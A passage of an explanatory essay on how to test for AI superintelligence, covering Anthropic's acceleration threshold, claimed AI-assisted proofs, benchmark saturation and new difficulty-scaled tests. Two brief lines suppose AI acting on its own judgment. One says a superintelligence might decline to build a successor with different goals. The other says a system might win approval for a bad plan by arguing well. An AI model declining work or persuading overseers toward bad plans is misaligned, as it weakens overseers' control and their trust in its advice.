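Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

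In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. The company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Based on METR's findings, Cotra thought observed progress was already fast enough.

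The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it matters little whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold in July. The disagreement between Anthropic and DeepMind is more informative. AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only one has measured a large speed-up, so the amount of code AI writes is evidently a poor guide to how much faster research is going.

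### Whether new ideas will still come from people

The mathematician Klainerman expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the major improvements in AI that require new ideas or fundamental changes of design. He accepts that AI has made impressive advances in mathematics, but argues that current systems pursue goals that people set for them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, while the great changes in science did not come from working faster within an existing framework. He asks what goal a programmer could have set that would have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

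He also compares self-improving AI to artificial life. Chemists have spent some 70 years trying to make a living cell from simple chemicals. They can make many of the parts but cannot get them to keep each other going. He argues that AI that improves one component under human direction is likewise very far from a system that sustains its own improvement.

METR's findings partly support Klainerman, since AI at Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of training. But he sets a higher bar than acceleration requires. Unlike a living cell, which has to work without chemists, an AI laboratory can speed up while it still relies on researchers. In Burtsev's model, people can stay involved permanently, as long as they check and use the AI's results efficiently.

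Acceleration may not require great ideas either. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. They attribute this mostly to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. AI is good at finding this kind of small improvement, where the results can be measured.

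His question about relativity is harder to answer, but the same doubt may wrongly rule out what natural selection did. Natural selection had the simple "goal" of leaving more descendants, yet it produced people who could invent general relativity. So a process with a simple aim can create a mind that goes beyond that aim. Evolution needed billions of years, though, and nobody has shown that training a language model will have the same result in any reasonable time.

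Choosing which experiments to run is a skill somewhere between making small improvements and having great ideas. An examiner could test it by asking AI models and human experts to design experiments for the same open-ended research tasks, then having one coding agent run them all so that coding skill would not affect the result. A model that learned as much as the experts with half the computing power would ease the shortage of chips. But because someone else would have chosen the research questions, a model could do very well on this test and still never come up with an idea like the transformer.

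Klainerman may therefore be right about ideas on that scale but wrong to expect little from self-improvement in the meantime. AI could speed up progress within the current approach for several years. If that approach then ran out of improvements, as in Burtsev's model, further progress would require a fundamentally new idea, and that would be the real test of Klainerman's prediction.

### A fast rate and a high level

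Self-improvement does not prove superintelligence, because a system can improve quickly while its ability is still low. Similarly, a two-year-old's vocabulary grows much faster than a professor's but is still smaller. The Darwin Gödel Machine failed on four out of five software faults in its test when it began rewriting itself, so a system does not have to be superhuman, or even competent, to improve itself. Compounding self-improvement does not prove superintelligence either. In Burtsev's model, it can begin at any level of ability, because it depends on how strongly gains feed back into research and how quickly the research gets harder.

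A superintelligence might show no self-improvement. Its owners could refuse to give it chips or access to its own code, or a law could forbid it to work on AI. It might decline to build a successor whose goals could differ from its own. Or it might already have found nearly all the improvements its hardware allows, so its progress would have almost stopped.

Good's argument does give examiners a firmer test, which is whether a system *could* do AI research better than people if its owners allowed it. A superintelligence should be able to, since AI research is one of the intellectual fields in which it has to surpass the best human groups. Examiners can give the system research problems and compare its results with those of a good laboratory, without letting it change itself. A system that fails is probably not superintelligent, because developers have more data, expertise and reason to make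 AI good at this work than at almost any other. The models METR studied in October 2026 fell short of that standard because they still needed people for the most important parts of building their successors.

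## Solving open problems and producing new ideas

No expert has solved an open problem and no model can have memorised its answer, so a system that solves one has gone beyond what people have already done. Most of the tests described so far cannot show this. Discovery is therefore potentially the strongest of the five signs, but a claimed discovery takes more work to assess than a test score.

### Four questions to ask of a discovery

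1. Was the problem open? Finding something again is less impressive than finding it first. When Claude put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check, Anthropic described the verification as the new part, since Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem itself in the 1990s.
2. Is the answer right? A wrong proof can convince people for years, and an experiment can fail when another laboratory repeats it.
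3. How much did people steer? They might choose the problem, suggest a method or reject bad drafts. In a 60-hour run on breaking ciphers, as Willison (2026) reports, people mainly encouraged Claude Mythos Preview not to give up and to find something worth publishing. Even that is a contribution, because somebody had to decide that the results so far were not good enough.
4. Did it need a new idea or a large search? A system can try a great many possibilities or see the problem in a new way, and most discoveries involve some of both.

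### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some easily located ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, so if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. But Alpöge released his as source code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with only a four-page note. At two seconds a line, reading the code once would take nearly five years of full-time work.

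Volunteers certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish:

- The statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Its wording was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
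- The code proves that statement. Otherwise it might prove something easier under the same name, so two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version.
- Every step is valid. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Michael Rubinstein's own computer checks later confirmed a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

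It is harder to tell how much the human contributed. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so an expert chose the direction, at least at first. In August, a research version of Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a different new result about the zeta function. The November success could be partly due to Alpöge's guidance, a better model, or both.

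Mathematicians also could not tell at first whether the proof contained a great new idea. They usually come to believe a proof by understanding it, but they knew this one was correct before anyone had explained why it worked.

### The invariant subspace problem

An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another while preserving addition and scaling. Many operators leave some smaller part of the space in place. Spinning a globe, for instance, moves nearly every point but keeps the axis fixed. The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting physicists use for quantum mechanics, maps some smaller part of that space into itself.

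The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The Swedish mathematician Per Enflo had shown decades earlier that the answer is no for some more general spaces, and in 2023 he posted a paper arguing that it is yes for Hilbert space. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, proving that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The problem was certainly open, since Enflo, a leading expert, had recently argued for the wrong answer.

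*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers. Claude's signature doesn't show who chose the problem, what hints the model had or how many other attempts failed. But the argument is short enough for a specialist to read in full, so other mathematicians can judge how original it is.

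### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest layout of cable that joins a group of towns. In the 1990s computer scientists found a method whose running time is proportional to the number of possible links, but it relies on random choices. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method without randomness and proved that no other such method can be faster by more than a constant factor, although nobody could say how fast it was.

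*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) proves that a minimum spanning tree can be found in linear time without randomness, matching the speed of randomized methods. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the best earlier deterministic methods were already so close to linear time that the difference is negligible on any real network.

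They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own contribution was verifying, simplifying and clarifying the argument. AI had a smaller role in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper from the same month that cites the spanning-tree result. It credits two versions of Astra with assisting on some of its proofs and with drafting.

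| Result | Answer | Human share, by the participants' account | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | True | Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| Invariant subspace problem | No, by counterexample | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the model's argument | Researchers and computer proof checkers |
| Minimum spanning trees | Linear time is possible without randomness | Three computer scientists verified, simplified and clarified | The three computer scientists |

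No independent party has measured how much people contributed in any of these cases. Anthropic benefits if Claude looks capable, so its accounts may understate what people did. Khanna, Putterman and Song had the opposite incentive because academics build careers on their own ideas, which makes their statement more convincing.

### A Maya site that was already on the map

Everyone knew these three problems were open. In most fields, somebody has to search the literature to find out whether something is already known, and the AI agents that spotted a Maya site in the Mexican jungle got this step wrong. *My AI Agents Found an Unmapped Maya Site* describes how Miotti asked the agents to search the literature and archives for the places they had flagged in about 1,200 square kilometres of scans. One agent replied that a major village did not seem to be registered.

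After Miotti announced the find, the archaeologist Sarah Parcak pointed out that a team led by Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published the site (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site*). The team's 2025 paper used scans of 95,000 square kilometres to estimate how many people had lived in the region. Miotti's post lists that paper among similar studies for its population estimate, evidently without anyone having noticed that its maps included this hilltop.

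O'Shei (2026) writes in *Lidar agents spot Maya ruins faster than they verify them* that the agents had treated an incomplete government register as proof that the site was new. Archaeologists may already know about a site that is missing from the register.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. That is a useful skill, but it is little evidence that a system can go beyond what people know.

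### Discoveries in the laboratory

In biology and medicine nothing like Lean exists, so people have to test an AI's idea by experiment.

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested it on a question they had already answered but not published. The question was how certain genetic parasites of bacteria came to be in so many species. Their experiments had shown that the parasites, which build their own protein shells, take tails from various viruses and use them to enter new kinds of cell. The AI ranked the same explanation first within about two days.

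This is good evidence that the answer was right, because the experiments were finished before the AI produced it. The evidence of originality is weaker. The team had reported in 2023 that the parasites use virus tails, and the AI had access to that paper. The AI still had to infer that tails from different viruses would let the parasites infect different species, which is a real but small step.

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib, developed to treat a disease that scars the lungs, has gone much further. The company used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of about 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by about 20 in the placebo group.

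The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is promising but does not establish that the drug works. People also chose the disease, made the compounds and ran the trial. A drug takes years to test, whereas volunteers checked the Riemann proof in a day, so the best evidence about AI in medicine will nearly always concern systems several generations old and may understate what current ones can do.

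### Choosing a problem worth solving

In all these cases, somebody had already decided the question was worth asking. Generations of mathematicians, for example, made the Riemann hypothesis famous because many other results depend on it.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, separates solving problems from choosing them in research on AI safety. People can hand over "number-go-up tasks", in which anyone can measure success with a number, even to an AI they do not trust. But people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

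Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement directly in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The model being tested sees both proposals in a pair and must say which the researchers preferred.

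| Who chose | Agreement with the researchers' labels |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026 | 60% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model did barely better than chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which can also be luck with so few pairs.

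The test is hard for people too. Before the discussions and filtering, Baig and colleagues estimated agreement among the researchers at 53%. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to the question.

TASTE could not detect superhuman judgement, because its labels record which projects experts prefer, not which would succeed. A system with better judgement than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and lose points. But the experts were confident about these pairs, and scores close to 50% are much better explained by poor judgement than by superhuman judgement. A better test would have models and experts choose among real proposals, then check several years later which ones succeeded.

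AI does better once someone has set the question. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts at the same research tasks. The contrast with TASTE suggests that choosing a question worth the effort and deciding how to investigate it are partly separate abilities.

### Hassabis's test

In early 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of whether AI can produce an idea of the highest order. He suggested training a system only on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. This would test Klainerman's doubt about relativity and avoid a problem with testing current models, which were trained on thousands of explanations of the theory.

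The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff date. Einstein had realised by 1907 that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same, and in 1911 he used this to predict that the sun would bend starlight. Mathematicians had also worked out how to describe curved spaces with any number of dimensions. A system with a 1911 cutoff would therefore start with the physical principle and most of the mathematics, and would have to work out how to combine them. That took Einstein four more years, so the test would still be severe, but a 1906 cutoff would make it much stricter.

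In 2026, Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and showed it results from landmark experiments. It sometimes suggested that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but it was too small to develop these ideas into a theory. Hla's choice of experiments also gave it a hint, because the physicists of the time had to work out which of many odd results mattered.

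A full-scale attempt would face two practical difficulties. The surviving digitised text from before 1911 is a small fraction of the trillions of tokens that developers use to train leading models, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. A single modern preface or misdated book in the collection could also reveal the answer, which would make a success hard to trust.

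Hassabis offered this as a test for AGI, although hardly any human could pass it. A system that passed would have matched one of the greatest physicists in history on one problem, but it would not have shown that it could outperform a whole research field.

### Is searching the same as having an insight?

Some people discount AI's discoveries because a computer can try things until one works. The refutation of the Jacobian conjecture seems to support their view. Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the conjecture in 1939. Roughly, it is that if a map built from polynomials changes volume by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found such a map that cannot be undone, as The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and others had verified this one by the next morning.

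However, nobody could find such a counterexample by trying possibilities blindly. Suppose a map has 60 coefficients, each a whole number from −10 to 10. There are about 10⁷⁹ such maps, and a computer that had tested a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10⁴⁹. Whatever found the counterexample must have been very good at judging where to look, which is a large part of what people mean by insight.

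Claude's work on the zeta function in August gives some idea of how much searching a model does. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the function's relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining earlier results. It wrote about 31 million tokens, which would take a person around nine months of working days to read. All 650 ideas from its first round failed. That is a lot of failed attempts for one mathematician, but perhaps not for a whole field, and it is far fewer than the 200 million positions that Deep Blue examined every second.

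Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so a system that outdid every scientist by searching would still qualify. But the objection does identify a weakness, since search works when a system can test each candidate quickly and cheaply, as it can in Lean. If every test took three months in a laboratory, 650 failures would take one team over 160 years. A system that depends on many attempts could be far ahead of people in mathematics and no better than them in medicine. An examiner could check for this by counting how many attempts a system needs for each success in a field where every attempt is slow and expensive.

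A discovery can also be correct without helping anyone understand the subject. In August 2026 Alpöge announced, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude, that the six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that readers would have difficulty with it. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, asks what an answer is worth if nobody understands how the AI reached it. Mathematicians value proofs largely for methods they can reuse, so an examiner should also test how well an AI system explains its results.

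### How many discoveries would be enough

Producing one famous proof would not be enough to show that an AI system is superintelligent, because people have done this working almost alone. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, mostly in secret, and Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture largely by himself.

The pace of results in 2026 is more impressive than any single one. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, and in the next 26 years people solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman proved. Then AI helped to solve two in less than eleven weeks. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, on 8 September, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI fully formalised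 its work in Lean. It also reports that Tristan Buckmaster had announced related progress with Alpöge only hours earlier, based on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, so people already had closely related ideas.

AI working with a few experts has recently outpaced the whole mathematical profession on famous problems. DeepMind's standard for superintelligence, beating a large group of experts at about ten times their speed, no longer looks out of reach in this one field. It can't yet be counted as met because the successes are spread across several models from two companies, and people helped with much of the work. Failures also usually go unreported, so nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the models attempted.

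An examiner could deal with all three by fixing a list in advance. Suppose that experts name ten open problems in each of 20 fields, from number theory to immunology and ancient history, and that people would normally solve 20 of the 200 in ten years. To be more than ten times as fast, a single system would have to solve more than 20 in one year without expert guidance. If it solved 25 but 18 of them were in mathematics and computer science, it would be fast enough but too narrow. Solutions in most of the 20 fields would be very strong evidence, because no person or research field has ever had such a record.

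A low score would be harder to interpret. Some of the problems might have no solution, and others might need a ten-year clinical trial or a document that no longer exists. Recent failures can also be a poor guide to later results. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before, but Alpöge and Claude proved it three months later.

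## Testing a system that is more capable than its examiners

Most tests use questions whose answers somebody already knows, which limits what they can measure. A bright ten-year-old and a professor of mathematics might both get full marks in a school arithmetic exam, so their marks would not show the difference in their ability. Examiners have the same problem with an AI system more capable than the people who wrote its test. If the system disagrees with their answer key, they may also be unable to tell which is right.

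### How tests run out

AI models went from solving about half of FrontierMath to nearly all of it in less than a year. The benchmark's 300 main problems can take expert mathematicians hours or days each, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), and another 50 are harder still. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that at least one model had solved 57% of the problems on at least one attempt. Epoch guessed that running all those models repeatedly would not raise the total above 70%. The writer Benjamin Todd put the best score at 94% by September 2026.

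OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could help its models score higher. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also reached 88% on the hardest tier, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

Some of the rise came from corrections to the test. Digital Applied reports that an audit by Epoch found small but critical errors in 42% of the original problems, and that all scores rose when Epoch released a corrected set in June 2026. In the worst case, a flawless mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original. As long as the experts can follow the system's answer, examiners can still find such errors by going back to them, as Chandra and colleagues did when GPT-6 Astra disagreed with their physics solutions.

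AI models have also reached high scores on many other tests. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) looked at 52 tests and found that at least one family of models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25 tests, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025, so the main reason no family had passed 80% on them was that they were new.

A perfect score can also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* Its training data probably described many of the historical vulnerabilities.

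Developers then have to rely on opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 got top marks on the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a high level of risk in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. A survey like this is reasonable while the researchers are better at the job than the model, but it would be useless for a model that had surpassed them.

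Greg Burnham's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the usual recipe for a test as text-only tasks that are easy to mark and that expert humans can do in several hours. Burnham calls this recipe obsolete and suggests giving up at least one part of it. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he and a colleague argue that saturation is less alarming than it seems, and they discuss how AI can speed up the writing of new tests. A test for superintelligence has to drop the requirement that people can do the tasks. Making the tasks longer or adding pictures only delays saturation, because a superintelligence can do any task that experts can, and its score will stop at the maximum.

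### Scales fitted to past results

Combining many tests into one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, delays the problem but does not remove it. The index builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time, using only the record of who got what right. In its simplest form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

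A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose the best model so far has an ability of 3, and every model has failed a certain problem. The best model's chance of solving it would be 0.7% if the problem's difficulty were 8, and about one in 24 million if it were 20. Both difficulties are consistent with every model having failed, so the method cannot determine which is correct. It also cannot measure the ability of a model that gets everything right.

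Epoch AI applies the method to whole tests instead of single questions, but the same limit holds. In September 2026, its *AI in math* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. These scores are useful for ranking models and noticing changes in the pace of progress. In simulations, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But no score on the scale marks the start of superintelligence, and the scale has most of the faults of the tests it is built from.

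### Easier to check than to solve

Examiners can mark a problem without being able to solve it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 1,022,117 could take someone with a pocket calculator well over a hundred divisions. Checking the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. This difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number, so a weak examiner can set and mark a factoring problem that no one can solve.

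Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A superintelligence might find a fast method, and factoring would then no longer be a good measure of anything else. But the discovery would be impressive, and examiners could confirm it by giving the system more numbers to factor.

Mathematics has the widest supply of problems whose solutions examiners can check but could not have found, because a computer can verify the proofs. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, has 68 significant problems that were still open in August. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them, and a system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes how hard questions with clean, simple answers are becoming harder to write, a difficulty that this kind of test avoids.

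A valid proof shows that the system was right, but not how hard the problem was. The best mathematicians may have tried and failed for decades to solve an open problem, or the problem may be easy and have attracted little attention. Solving 40 of the 68 would therefore be strong evidence that the system's ability exceeds what people had managed, but only a rough guide to how far.

Checking helps much less in strategy and policy. Suppose a system proposes reforming a country's schools. The results might take 20 years to appear, and nobody could rerun those years without the reform to see what difference it made. Experts could judge the plan on paper, but if it was better than anything they could have designed, they might mistake its best features for errors. They could also approve a bad plan because the system argued for it well. In chess, by contrast, a grandmaster may not understand a program's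 move, but the game is over in a few hours and the result is clear.

Examiners can partly test a system's long-term plans by checking its short-term forecasts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. If a system proposes a 20-year plan for school reform, examiners could ask it what the reform would do in its first year, then wait and see. Accurate answers would be some reason to trust the plan, though a reform can go well for a year and then fail. New research directions are similarly hard to test, because their value may be clear only years later.

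### The Legg-Hutter measure

In theory, a measure of intelligence does not need human test-takers or human-written questions. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published one that Genewein and colleagues later drew on. It scores an agent on every task that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- **Υ** (upsilon) is the intelligence score.
- **π** (pi) is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that acts.
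- **μ** (mu) is an environment, meaning a simulated world together with a rule for giving rewards in it.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and **Σ** means adding up the results for all of them.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1.

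Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. An invented example with only three environments shows the effect.

| Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | | **0.575** | **0.638** |

Agent B does more than twice as well as agent A in two of the three environments, but its overall lead is small because the simplest environment counts most. A common objection to the measure is that it gives simple environments too much weight. If the shortest program that simulated a hospital were a million bits long, running the hospital brilliantly would add almost nothing to the score. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could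 count only tasks of human interest, but somebody would then have to decide which tasks those are.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible average score across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. It starts by treating each environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable. It then rules out or lowers the probability of those that fit its observations badly, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when it expects the information to increase that reward, and stops when it is sure enough. Another agent can still beat it at a particular task. For example, a chess program would defeat a newly started AIXI, which would not yet know the rules.

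Neither the score nor AIXI can be computed. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some environment, one has to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those will run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. AIXI needs the same information, because it has to weigh every program that might describe the world. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but for the simplest versions, steady gains in intelligence require very rapidly growing amounts of power.

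### Pattern problems from a weaker model

A practical test can keep the idea of measuring difficulty by the length of a description. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, used small AI models to set problems for much stronger ones. Each problem is a sequence, and the stronger model has to continue it. He built the test as follows:

1. A cheap commercial model invents a rule, such as taking the months in order, reversing each name, keeping three letters and adding a number.
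2. The same model follows the rule several times, and he keeps it only if the resulting sequences agree.
3. He increases the number of terms on show until no rival rule of similar length fits them but continues differently. For example, *a, b, b, c, c* is too short, because the next letter could be *c* or *d*.
4. A small model that fits on a single modest graphics card sees these terms together with various hints. If it continues the sequence correctly with one of them, the problem is certified.
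5. The model under test sees the same terms without a hint and has to give the next five, all correct.

The small model never has to discover the rule. It only has to follow the rule, or a hint about it, which is why it can certify problems it could not solve. The hint also provides the measure of difficulty:

difficulty in bits = bits in the cheapest hint that works + log₂(reasoning steps)

The number of bits in a hint depends on how likely the small model is to produce those words after seeing the sequence. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 contains 10 bits. Reasoning steps are the tokens the small model writes before giving its answer.

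The formula comes from computer scientist Leonid Levin's work on search. Suppose a solver tries possible hints one after another, starting with the most likely. Finding a 40-bit hint could take about 2⁴⁰ attempts. If each attempt takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps, the search could take about 2⁵⁰ steps, so the difficulty is 40 + 10 = 50 bits. A 60-bit problem would take about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many steps.

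One real problem interleaves Michelin's three star ratings, the basic tastes and the days of the week. The 13 terms shown include only four tastes: sweet, sour, salty and bitter. Without help, the small model Qwen3-14B went back to sweet and got the next term wrong. The hint "basic tastes" did not help, but "5 basic tastes" did, because it implied that umami was missing. That hint counts for 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens the model wrote add 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits. Several stronger models also went back to sweet, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right on all three of its attempts.

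### Results from twelve models

Hernández-Orallo began with 151 problems and tested twelve models, from tiny open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. He measured difficulty with three small models. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose.

| Small model | Problems certified | Correlation between difficulty and success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 |
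| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 |

With Qwen3-14B as the small model, estimated ability also had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on the Epoch index, which covers ten of the twelve models. The ranking of the twelve was nearly the same with all three small models, but the ability estimates were about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model. On the fitted curve, its chance of success falls below one in three at 190 bits. The hardest certified problem is 380 bits, which leaves a range of about 190 bits for measuring better systems. This remaining range is the most important result for superintelligence. A scale fitted to past results could not have placed problems there in advance.

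But the range contains only ten problems. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 27% of its attempts and solved two of the ten problems on most attempts. With so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Hernández-Orallo did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and part of the range may already be too easy for them.

The number of bits is also only an upper limit on difficulty. The procedure tries a limited number of hints, so an untried hint may give a lower number, and a clever solver may notice something that no hint mentions. Counting the characters in the original rule predicted success almost as well, with a correlation of −0.68. The search calculation gives the scale a clear meaning, but the evidence does not yet show that it measures difficulty much better than simpler methods.

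Afterwards, Hernández-Orallo found that three of the 51 problems had a simpler reading than intended. In one, the rule was to take the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but every number shown was below 10, so the models continued with ordinary Fibonacci numbers and were marked wrong. All three problems were well below 190 bits, and removing them strengthened the correlation to −0.84. They still show a risk of using a weak examiner, because the procedure rejects a problem only if it finds a rival rule, and a superintelligence might see a good one that the procedure missed.

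Even a perfect version of this test would cover only pattern-finding in short sequences, most of them based on English and Western culture. A system could be superhuman at it and still be unable to run a project or negotiate a contract. Hernández-Orallo presents it as the first in a series of tests and suggests small games as the next step, with difficulty measured by the shortest description of a winning strategy instead of the game.

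### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (2026), also use program length but reach a much harsher verdict on language models. They gave models short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. A correct formula that captures a pattern can earn full credit. Listing the positions of the ones earns at most a tenth of full credit, and printing the sequence earns at most a hundredth.

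The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1 because it only listed positions. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim that their test can be used to assess any claim of AGI or superintelligence, that newer models often do worse than older ones, and that further progress will require combining language models with symbolic methods. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* adds that leading models are still far from superintelligence. However, the published ranking includes models such as Claude 3.7 and o1-mini, so it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

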